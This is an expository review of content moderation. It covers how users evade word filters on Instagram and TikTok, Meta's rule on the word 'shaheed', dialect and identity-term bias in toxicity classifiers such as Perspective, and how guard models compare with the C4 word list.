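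However, the ban could plausibly have backfired by leading people to more tags. The researchers explained that a search had previously led only to the tag a person typed, but after the ban it brought up dozens of similar tags that Instagram had not restricted.

*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) tracked spelling changes in more than two million posts from the same community. Variant spellings became more frequent over time and moved further from the original. In the title, for example, the second tag changes one letter of the first, and the third also adds a letter. Newcomers drove the change. Those who adopted the more distant spellings tended to stay active longer, and posts with these spellings received more likes.

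This suggests the misspellings did more than avoid the filter. Stewart and colleagues note that distinctive language helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. If a respelled tag becomes a sign of membership, people have a reason to keep using it after a platform lifts the ban.

Instagram could have tried approximate matching, which can catch variants of a word without listing them. Counting only the 26 letters, 434 different strings are one insertion, deletion or substitution away from "anorexia", and more than 40,000 are two away. But a filter that allowed two edits would also match "anoxia", a lack of oxygen in the body, and short words usually have many more ordinary words close to them.

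The researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to help organisations when someone selects a tag. Instagram could also suggest recovery-related terms in the search box instead of similar tags. A warning gives people less reason to respell a tag than a ban does, so the platform would be more likely to recognise the tag and offer help.

### Algospeak on TikTok

*How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) defines algospeak as deliberately shortening, misspelling or substituting words in social media posts. Well-known examples are "seggs" for "sex" and "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide". People use them because they expect a platform's automatic moderation to remove or hide posts containing the usual words.

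In June 2022 the same three researchers collected 70 such substitutes from news articles and social media. About 40% stood for words to do with sex, sexuality or the body, and five stood for Covid-19 or the pandemic. The researchers then searched TikTok for videos containing the substitutes and interviewed 19 of their creators. The interviewees were 19 to 32 years old, mostly American, and had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. The topics of their videos included sex education, sexual assault, lesbian and gay life, books and pole dancing.

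Most of the creators thought that TikTok searched captions, hashtags and on-screen text for keywords. One said TikTok had removed her educational video for harassment because its text contained the word "harassment", and that the video stayed up once she had partly disguised the word. Another reported that a video mentioning "gay" and "trans" reached TikTok's main feed only on the eleventh attempt, with many of the words changed. A sex educator had a video removed that contained an anatomical diagram.

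The interviews show that people use algospeak for harmless subjects, but not what share of its users do. The researchers left out videos with graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism, partly to protect themselves, so they had removed many of the harmful uses before choosing whom to interview. For example, they excluded a video that used a snowflake emoji to mean cocaine. Only about a tenth of the creators they contacted agreed to take part.

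Kendra Calhoun, a linguist who studies the same habit, calls it "linguistic self-censorship". She told the University of Illinois News Bureau that TikTok's moderation most affects people who are already marginalised. Several of the creators interviewed believed this too, especially those who made videos about lesbian and gay life. The interviews are weaker evidence about race, because 16 of the 19 creators were white.

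#### Does the filter exist?

By 2022, the blocklist for TikTok's search function already contained some algospeak. When researchers searched for 70 algospeak substitutes, three returned no videos, and TikTok instead showed a reminder of its rules or the number of a crisis helpline. Two of the three were puns on "suicide" and the other was a respelling of "weed".

The evidence that TikTok applies a word filter to the videos themselves is indirect. Creators inferred the filter from what the platform removed, but a classifier, a human moderator or a complaint from another user could have caused the same removals. Many suspected that viewers had reported their videos out of spite. One creator had spoken openly about abortion rights and was surprised that others felt they had to disguise the word "abortion".

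Creators can't easily tell from experience whether they need to disguise a word. If a video with a disguised word stays up, the disguise seems to have worked, but TikTok might have left the undisguised version up too. To find out, the creator would have to post both versions and risk a penalty. Algospeak can therefore spread whether or not a filter blocks the original word, and keeping the blocklist secret encourages people to avoid words that aren't on it.

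Where a filter does exist, substitutes eventually stop working. "The platform learns," Klug says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, and people then move to new codes, images or gestures. The creators had noticed this with "seggs", and some had switched to emojis or started whispering certain words. Sex educators are among the people who write "seggs", so a filter that adds it will catch them again.

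### Meta's rule on the word "shaheed"

A TikTok creator can replace "sex" with a joke spelling, but it is a lot to ask someone writing about a dead relative to do the same. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, treated the Arabic word "shaheed" (usually translated as "martyr") as praise. Until 2024 it removed any post it found that applied the word to a person on its list of dangerous individuals.

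The rule was narrower than an ordinary blocklist because it applied only to posts that also referred to a listed person. Meta keeps most of that list secret, so users could not know whom the rule covered. The rule made no exception for news reports or neutral discussion. A removal counted as a "severe strike", which could get an account suspended sooner.

Meta began to reconsider the rule in 2020 but could not agree on a new one. In February 2023 it asked for advice from the Oversight Board, which it funds to review its content decisions. The Board replied in March 2024. Such advice is not binding on Meta (Fortune, *Meta reverses policy on a controversial Arabic term*, 2024).

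The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024) lists many meanings of "shaheed" that the translation "martyr" leaves out. The word can mean bearing witness, and it is also a first name and, in some regions, a surname. People use it for someone who dies while performing a religious duty, while serving their country, or in an accident or natural disaster. It also refers to victims of terrorism, and New Zealand's government told the Board that it had used the plural for the people killed in the Christchurch mosque shootings.

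Meta told the Board that "shaheed" probably caused more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The opinion gives no percentage and no count of the mistakes, but it describes posts that the rule would remove, such as a complaint about the state of a road whose official name includes "shaheed" and the name of a listed person, or a human rights worker's report that a government had executed a listed person without trial. The rule allowed a family to call a relative killed in an attack "shaheed" while condemning the attackers by name, but the Board thought moderators would probably remove such a post by mistake.

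After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, the Board commissioned a review of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word. Only two supported Hamas. Nearly all described Palestinian casualties and mentioned no listed person or group. This is strong evidence that the word alone is a poor sign of support for terrorism, but weaker evidence about how well Meta's rule worked, because the rule applied only to posts about listed people. The review also could not include posts that Meta had already removed.

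#### The contextual test

Meta suggested removing posts that called listed people "shaheed" only if the posts broke another rule or contained one of six signals of violence. The Board supported this approach but shortened the list of signals.

| Signal proposed by Meta | The Board's decision |
|---|---|
| Picture of a weapon | Accepted |
| Intention to carry or use a weapon, or a call to do so | Accepted |
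| Reference to a known violent incident | Narrowed to events on Meta's own list, such as terrorist attacks |
| Military language | Rejected as too broad |
| Reference to arson, looting or other destruction | Rejected as too broad |
| Support for violence against people | Rejected because another rule already covers it |

Even a post with one of these signals could stay up if it reported on the person, condemned them or discussed them neutrally. The Board added this exception because news reports about a dead militant often show him with a gun.

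Meta had also offered a version in which moderators would first have to establish that a post had a permitted purpose, such as news reporting, but warned that this would require much more human review and produce more errors. The Board's test uses more context than the old rule, but it is easier to apply than this version because moderators first look for particular features, such as a weapon, and judge the writer's purpose only if they find one.

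A minority of the Board disagreed. Some argued that terrorist groups use "shaheed" to glorify killers, which can help them recruit, and that this justified the ban despite its effect on ordinary speech. Others pointed out that nobody had good data on the harm or the wrongful removals, and preferred to err on the side of safety. The majority replied that no research had found the word to cause violence, while the ban clearly restricted ordinary speech. They added that Meta's bans on glorifying terrorism would remain.

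Before deciding, Meta had staff label real posts from countries where "shaheed" is common, to see what the shorter list of three signals would let through. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) reports that these signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech too much. The paper doesn't give the number of posts or any error rates. On July 2, 2024, Meta agreed to adopt the three-signal test in full.

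CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024) warned that ending the blanket ban removed a safeguard when Meta was already failing to enforce its rules on pro-terror content. The digital rights group SMEX welcomed the change but called Meta's response vague and objected that the company still would not disclose which terms it bans completely.

The Oversight Board later tried to measure the effect. Its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) compared 31,498 posts from March to August 2024 and October 2024 to April 2025, and found that the daily number of posts containing "shaheed" with more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. Israel's killing of the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas in the autumn of 2024 probably caused some of the rise, since many people would have used the word for them whatever Meta's rule was. The figure also doesn't show how many of the additional posts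 were harmless.

### How a list loses recall

In all of these cases, people change their wording once they know about a filter. A list's recall therefore tends to fall after a platform starts using it, even if the amount of harmful material stays the same. Its precision can rise or fall, depending on which users adapt faster.

Suppose that 1,000 harmful posts appear each month and 900 of them contain a listed word, as do 900 harmless posts. Recall starts at 90% and precision at 50%. If a share *a* of the remaining harmful users of the word switches to a substitute each month, then after *t* months

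recall = 0.9 × (1 − a)^t.

The harmless users switch at their own rate, *b*. The table shows the result after a year for three invented pairs of rates.

| Harmful users switching per month | Harmless users switching per month | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 49% | 38% |
| 5% | 5% | 49% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 49% | 66% |

Critics of word lists usually have the first row in mind. Committed users learn substitutes from one another, while people with harmless purposes don't know the filter exists and keep triggering it. A family in mourning or a resident complaining about a road fits that description. TikTok's sex educators are closer to the third row, because they post constantly and lose income or viewers when a video disappears, which gives them good reason to learn which words to avoid.

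Whether a filter catches someone therefore often depends on their experience with the platform rather than their intent. Regular users adapt, whether they are promoting an eating disorder or explaining contraception, while occasional users do not. None of these studies measured *a* or *b*, so we don't know which row is typical.

A platform may not notice the loss of recall. If it tests its list on harmful posts collected when it compiled the list, the score will stay at 90%. Counting removals won't reveal the loss either, because the count could fall if people stopped posting harmful material or if they respelled it. To detect the change, the platform has to keep collecting new harmful posts without relying on the list, for example by following up users' complaints.

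Updating the list can restore recall for a time, which is why China's standard recommends weekly updates. But each new substitute also has harmless uses, as "river crab" does. Deleting old entries matters too, because an entry that harmful users have abandoned still blocks everyone else who uses the term.

### Whether an evadable list is still worth having

Even so, defenders of word lists can argue that a list makes abuse harder. Someone who types a slur in anger may not bother to disguise it. A teenager who is only curious about an eating disorder may give up when a search finds nothing. On this view, a list succeeds if it stops casual users, even though determined ones get through.

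A different kind of barrier provides some evidence that word filters affect newcomers but have almost no effect on committed users. When Reddit restricted access to some toxic communities without closing them, the communities recruited new members more slowly, but existing members went on writing in the same way.

The Instagram studies can't test it properly, because they observed only people who posted, not those who gave up. They do suggest that a barrier works only if it stays hard to get past and doesn't make the community more attractive. Instagram's search seems to have undone much of the ban's effect by displaying the variant spellings. The newcomers who joined used the most extreme spellings and stayed longer, though they may have been the most committed of those who tried.

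The argument is most convincing for words that have few harmless uses and are harmful in themselves. A slur in a public comment can hurt its target immediately, so stopping even half of the casual uses is worthwhile. The argument is much weaker for "shaheed", because a militant group's supporters can praise a dead fighter in other words, while the ban burdens millions of Arabic speakers and others whose languages have borrowed the word.

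Platforms could settle much of this by publishing how well their filters perform. The Oversight Board asked Meta to report the precision and recall of the classifiers that enforce its rules on dangerous organisations, in a form that allowed comparison across languages. Meta said it would keep testing their accuracy but did not intend to share the results. According to the Board, however, Meta did audit its lists of slurs in 22 countries that held elections in 2024, to make enforcement more accurate.

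## Toxicity classifiers that flag dialects and identity terms

A trained classifier could in principle tell an insult from a news report about one, and nobody has to add each new misspelling by hand, so it seems to avoid most of the problems with word lists. The best-known example is Perspective API, the toxicity scorer that Welbl, Longpre and others used to filter training data.

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017 after working with Wikimedia on online abuse. A website sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that its users included the *New York Times* and Vox Media. Perspective was free and eventually covered 18 languages.

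### How a classifier learns a word list

A toxicity classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, not from a list of bad words. Training adjusts it until its scores match the labels. If a word occurs mostly in toxic examples, treating the word itself as toxic is an easy way to improve the match.

This happened to Jigsaw's early classifiers, as Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, describe. The classifiers had learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, and they gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, then

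P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%.

A classifier that labeled every comment containing this word toxic would be right more often than wrong. By the same calculation, 38% of comments containing "homosexual" are toxic, compared with 19% for "Muslim", 11% for "black" and 6% for "heterosexual".

The shortcut can develop even if every label is correct. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the developers checked the labels and found them accurate, but a second check showed that most training comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were toxic. Dixon's figures imply this for "gay" but not for "black" or "Muslim". However, a term can raise a score even if most comments containing it aren't toxic, as long as it is more common in toxic comments than in others.

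In slides published by Data Council, a conference organiser, the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82 for toxicity, and a one-line definition of "Muslim" scored 0.46. People test sentences to find which words a classifier flags, because it has no readable list like Shutterstock's.

### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues measured the problem with templates. They wrote toxic and harmless sentences with a gap for an identity term, and filled the gap with 51 different terms to make 77,000 examples. Because the sentences were otherwise identical, differences in error rates had to come from the terms. They added these up as

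Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|,

where FPR is the false positive rate for all terms together and FPRₜ is the rate for term t. A total of zero would mean that the classifier made this kind of error equally often for every term.

To weaken the association, they added 4,620 Wikipedia passages containing the affected terms. This brought the share of toxic examples for each term down to the average. They did this separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short. They assumed the passages were harmless, and in a check of 1,000, 99.5% were. For comparison, they trained classifiers with the same number of random Wikipedia passages.

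The last column of the table gives the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one.

| Training data | Differences in false positives | Differences in false negatives | AUC on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 |
| Random passages added | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 |
| Harmless passages with identity terms added | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 |

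A sum over 51 terms can't exceed 51, so these totals presumably combine the ten classifiers the researchers trained for each row. If so, the average gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10.

The remedy barely reduced overall performance, but more than two-thirds of the differences remained. It also requires someone to choose the terms, so which groups benefit depends on a hand-made word list.

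On a site that deletes high-scoring comments, the remaining bias makes it hard to discuss gay life. But if moderators read high-scoring comments first and publish the harmless ones, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others.

### Labels that mistake a dialect for abuse

A shortage of harmless examples is only one possible cause of bias. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) also mentions the make-up of a site's users and the prejudices of the people who label the comments. Adding examples won't help much if the same people mislabel the new ones too.

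Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of labelled tweets. One had about 25,000 tweets that researchers had gathered with a hate-speech lexicon for *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, and the other had about 100,000. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with the detector that Dodge and colleagues later used on C4. Its makers built it for tweets, so it should work better here than on C4. In both collections, labellers were more likely to call a tweet offensive or abusive if it was probably in African American English (AAE).

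The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The table shows how often it flagged tweets that the labellers had considered acceptable.

| Training tweets | Wrong label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000, gathered with a lexicon | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on AAE tweets than on White-aligned ones, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%. The labellers must have called the great majority of the AAE tweets offensive, and the classifier scored well by agreeing with them. This was partly because the lexicon used to collect the tweets excluded everyday AAE that didn't contain a listed term.

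On a separate set of tweets, the first classifier rated tweets in AAE as offensive about twice as often as tweets in White-aligned English. It also rated tweets by people who said they were African American as offensive 1.5 times as often as tweets by people who said they were white. The second comparison doesn't depend on the dialect detector. But nobody had labelled these tweets as offensive or not, so treating either gap as bias requires assuming that the groups write offensive tweets equally often.

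Perspective had a similar problem. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave "I saw his ass yesterday", an ordinary way of saying the same thing in AAE, 95%.

Sap and colleagues tested whether labellers would change their minds if they knew more. They asked crowdworkers about 1,351 tweets, with different workers in each of three groups. One group saw only the tweet, another also learned its probable dialect, and the third was told to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

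| What the workers considered | "Offensive to you?" | "Offensive to anyone?" |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Its dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| The author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the differences from the first row were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on whether workers were offended themselves. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that labels depend on what labellers know about the writer, but it had no separate judgments by AAE speakers to establish whether the new labels were right.

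### Why automatic corrections helped only partly

Relabelling a large collection with better instructions is expensive. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested whether software could correct a classifier without new labels. They tried two approaches on the larger of the two collections.

In debiased training, the main classifier trains alongside a simple model whose only input is a suspect feature, such as the number of swear words. Because the simple model already accounts for the swear words, training pushes the main classifier to learn from other features. Data filtering removes the training examples that a model classifies easily, on the theory that shortcuts are enough to classify them. The researchers kept a third of the examples.

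The table shows the share of harmless tweets that each classifier flagged, along with F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Correction | With swear words | With minority identity terms | In AAE | F1 on all tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 10.2% | 16.8% | 92.3 |
| Debiased training for swear words | 43.7% | 14.0% | not given | 85.6 |
| Debiased training for dialect | not given | not given | 16.1% | 92.3 |
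| Filtering, hardest third kept | 62.0% | 6.3% | 13.7% | 92.6 |
| Some AAE tweets relabelled | not given | not given | 12.7% | 91.6 |

Debiased training cut false alarms about swearing by a third but increased false alarms about identity terms. It also lowered F1, because swearing is often real evidence of abuse and debiased training led the classifier to ignore it. Filtering kept F1 high but barely reduced false alarms about swearing.

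Neither approach corrects wrong labels. Filtering may even increase their proportion, because it keeps the tweets whose labels are hard for a model to predict, including harmless tweets labelled toxic. In a test on 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race, the uncorrected classifier flagged African Americans' tweets 1.74 times as often as white people's. The ratio was 1.84 for a classifier trained on only the hardest third of the training tweets, even though it wrongly flagged tweets in African American English less often.

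For the last row of the table, the researchers had the language model GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in White-aligned English. If people had labelled the original toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, the researchers changed the original's label. This affected 954 of 8,260 toxic AAE tweets and lowered the racial ratio to 1.53, the best result of any method.

Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84% of them. They warn against using the method in practice, because GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE and could add toxic language. They recommend having AAE speakers or experts label the tweets instead.

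### HateCheck's paired sentences

A test set with the same labelling mistakes as the training data can't reveal those mistakes, so Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote their own sentences for *HateCheck*. They interviewed 21 people from 16 organisations that deal with online hate, then made 29 tests, each for one kind of sentence. The harmless sentences differ as little as possible from hateful ones, for example "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants". They had five annotators check the label of each sentence, and kept 3,728.

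They tested Perspective, a commercial filter called SiftNinja, and two classifiers based on the small language model BERT. The BERT classifiers were trained on the same two tweet collections that Sap and colleagues studied. The table shows each system's accuracy, in percent, on some of the tests. A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use about themselves, and counter-speech is a reply that opposes hate.

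| Kind of sentence | Correct label | BERT (25,000 tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with a slur | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slur | Harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Implied hate without a slur | Hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Negated hate | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech quoting hate | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
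| Counter-speech mentioning hate | Harmless | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Neutral mention of a group | Harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Praise for a group | Harmless | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Harmless swearing | Harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| All 29 tests | Both | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

SiftNinja's high scores on harmless sentences mean little because it recognised only 9% of the hateful ones. But it flagged half of the hateful uses of slurs and four-fifths of the reclaimed uses, roughly as a list of slurs would.

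Perspective was better than a word list in some ways. It accepted harmless swearing, and it caught 74% of hateful sentences with spaces between the letters of a word. But it usually failed when a few words reversed the meaning, as in "No Muslim deserves to die".

Its errors on reclaimed slurs also depended heavily on the word. It classified 23 of 81 sentences correctly, and all 23 contained "queer" or "bitch". It misclassified all 51 sentences that contained the n-word or either of two slurs for gay men, as a blocklist of those words would have.

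*HateCheck*'s sentences average only nine words. A good score on one of its tests shows only that a system lacks the weakness that test targets. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of these languages have no direct equivalents.

### Commercial services in 2024

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. The table compares results on two of their four test sets. ToxiGen is partly machine-written, and most of its hateful text contains no slurs. HateXplain consists of short posts with open abuse.

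| Service | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

OpenAI's 33.2% may be a misprint, since the accuracy the audit reports for OpenAI on ToxiGen implies a miss rate of about 54%. Either way, every service missed much more hate when it came without slurs and flagged many more harmless posts in the collection of open abuse, as one would expect from a word list.

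The researchers also replaced minority terms with the corresponding majority terms and compared the scores, partly using templates from Dixon and colleagues. Most minority terms raised the score. Terms for gay people raised it most, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Latin American people usually lowered the score, which may help explain why the services tended to miss hate against them.

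### Has newer training data reduced the bias?

Much of the evidence against classifiers is old, and their defenders can reply that developers have since trained them on better data. Jigsaw's *Research* page describes a public competition based on about two million comments from the Civil Comments platform. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues note that the competition addressed the bias Jigsaw had found in its own system.

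Some measurements support the reply. In the HateCheck tests of December 2020, Perspective got 84% of neutral identity statements right, and its accuracy varied by about one percentage point across seven target groups. In the 2024 audit, Perspective had the fewest false alarms on ToxiGen. When Hartmann and colleagues examined a sample of each service's errors, neutral identity terms accounted for 6% of Perspective's false alarms, compared with 15 to 27% for the other four.

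Perspective had a low rate of false alarms on ToxiGen, but it flagged very little there and missed three-quarters of the hate. AUC allows a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the cut-off. Perspective's AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments, about what Jigsaw reported from its own tests, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three sets. The newer data may therefore have helped mainly on comments similar to those Jigsaw had collected. Even on Civil Comments, a related measure was lower for comments about LGBTQ people (0.86) and Black people (0.87) than for comments about any other group.

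Researchers can't trace the improvement to particular data either, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that used a later version to rescore a widely used set of prompts. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number rated toxic. Without human labels, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from fewer false alarms and how much from more missed abuse. Because the model changed, toxicity scores from different years, including those from Welbl and Longpre, may not be comparable.

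The reply is convincing for neutral sentences that name a group, at least in Perspective's case. It is less clear how much bias against dialect remains, because the main studies of AAE date from 2019 to 2021. Newer evidence on reclaimed slurs mostly shows classifiers performing poorly.

### Reclaimed slurs and queer slang

*SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two hate-speech classifiers on queer slang, including the one used to filter the Dolma corpus. Both rated examples with reclaimed slurs as the most toxic, but some other slang scored just as high, such as "cunt", which can mean "amazing" in queer slang. The researchers suspect that the classifiers had learned only its use as an insult. Dolma's classifier gave its highest scores to gay men's slang, while the other gave its highest to bisexual women's.

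Even a classifier that interpreted slang correctly would need information about who was speaking. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, had 21 people label social media posts containing the n-word, a slur for gay men or "bitch", with 100 posts for each word. The labellers, who all belonged to the group that the word targets, said whether they would report each post if its writer belonged to the group and whether they would if the writer did not. Except with "bitch", Perspective's scores were closer to their answers for an outsider, so in effect it tended to score posts by members of the group as if outsiders had written them.

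The labellers also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, they scored 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the slur against gay men and 0.21 for "bitch". HateCheck's annotators had scored 0.93 on a similar scale, but Röttger and colleagues had avoided sentences without a clear answer. The group that labelled the slurs was small, and the researchers recruited it through networks for people in AI, so the exact figures may not hold more widely. Still, the disagreement casts doubt on the idea that hiring labellers from the right community would produce one correct label for every post.

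*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general language models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems on the same 300 posts. No system reliably agreed with the community's labels, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Being built for moderation made little difference. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

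Some of these errors may come from the test. For several systems, the researchers counted any "unsafe" verdict as judging the slur derogatory, even though the system could have objected to something else in the post. All the general models are also well behind the leading ones of late 2026. The labellers disagreed so much that no system could have matched them all, but that doesn't explain why every system did worst on the language of Black communities.

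### The end of Perspective

Websites that use Perspective will soon have to choose one of these newer systems or do without. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool has fallen.

The closure also affects research. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They have published its scores for 5.9 million texts so that people can compare later systems with it. Researchers can use these scores to show that Perspective overrated the toxicity of a dialect, but they cannot tell whether the cause was the labellers, their instructions or the comments they saw, because Jigsaw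 never fully documented these. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models and labelling guidelines before they become unavailable.

Perspective's training data will remain in use after the service closes. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, and Dolma's hate-speech filter were both trained on comments from Jigsaw's public competitions. Detoxify's documentation warns that it rates profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent.

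## Guard models compared with word lists

Because a guard model reads the whole text, it should be able to tell a question about killing a frozen program from one about killing a person. The evidence from 2026 seems contradictory. An audit of web text found that some guards agree with the C4 word list more than with one another. But when researchers gave guards harmless prompts containing alarming words, good guards accepted about 95% of the prompts.

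### Agreement with the C4 word list

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues extended Stranisci and Hardmeier's earlier comparison of filters to guard models in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026). They searched 102,727 English pages from a 2024 web crawl for sentences that mention people, genders or nationalities, and ran four pretraining filters and three guard models on those sentences. The filters were the Shutterstock list behind C4, the HateBase list, Dolma's toxicity classifier, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guards were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, all of similar size.

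To compare the systems, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of sentences that two systems classify the same way, and pₑ is the share expected if their classifications were unrelated. Two systems that each flag a random 10% of sentences will agree on 82% of them, mostly sentences that neither flags. If two systems with the same flag rate agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

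| | Shutterstock list | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.25 | | |
| MD-Judge | 0.50 | 0.34 | |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each agreed with the word list more than with Llama Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guard.

Agreement between a guard model and a word list doesn't show that the guard only matches words. Both may be right, since a sexually explicit sentence usually contains a sexual word. Kappa counts both these correct flags and harmless sentences that both systems flag by mistake as agreement.

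The guards also flagged material that the list was never meant to find. On the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, about a third of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property and another third concerned privacy. However, each guard flagged only 1.5% to 4.2% of these sentences.

### Flag rates for women and transgender people

The audit also compared how often each system flagged sentences that mention different groups. All figures in the table are percentages.

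| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| HateBase list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The guard models' rates follow the same pattern as the Shutterstock list's. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that developers remove mentions of marginalised groups before training and then suppress them again when people use the model.

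These are not rates for ordinary web text, because the researchers say they calculated them on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. That choice can create a gap between groups even if a guard ignores gender. Suppose a guard flags 60% of the sentences that match the Shutterstock list and 10% of the others, whoever they mention. It would flag

cisgender: 0.485 × 60% + 0.515 × 10% ≈ 34%

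transgender: 0.768 × 60% + 0.232 × 10% ≈ 48%.

MD-Judge flagged 33% of the sentences about men and 48% of those about women. The same invented guard would flag 34% and 41%, a gap about half as large. The gaps could therefore arise largely because more of the selected sentences about women and transgender people contained sexual words.

The guards may still treat the groups unfairly. If many of the matching sentences were harmless, a guard that repeated the list's mistakes would be unfair for the same reason the list is. Checking this would require comparing the groups on sentences that people had judged harmless.

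The published rates also don't fit the description of the sample. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, as described, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100% for each group, but they add up to 77% for cisgender mentions and for men. The sample for the kappa figures is reported as 308,308 sentences, but its two parts add up to 329,869. The direction of the gaps may well be right, but the exact percentages are doubtful.

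The most extreme result was for sentences mentioning Central America, of which Llama Guard flagged 95.9% and the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3%. Llama Guard flagged only 6.5% of sentences mentioning Western Europe. Rates so close to 100% suggest that many of the Central America sentences came from similar pages, perhaps sexual advertisements. If so, the rates are weak evidence of how guards treat Central Americans in general.

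### What two annotators would have kept

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guards flagged.

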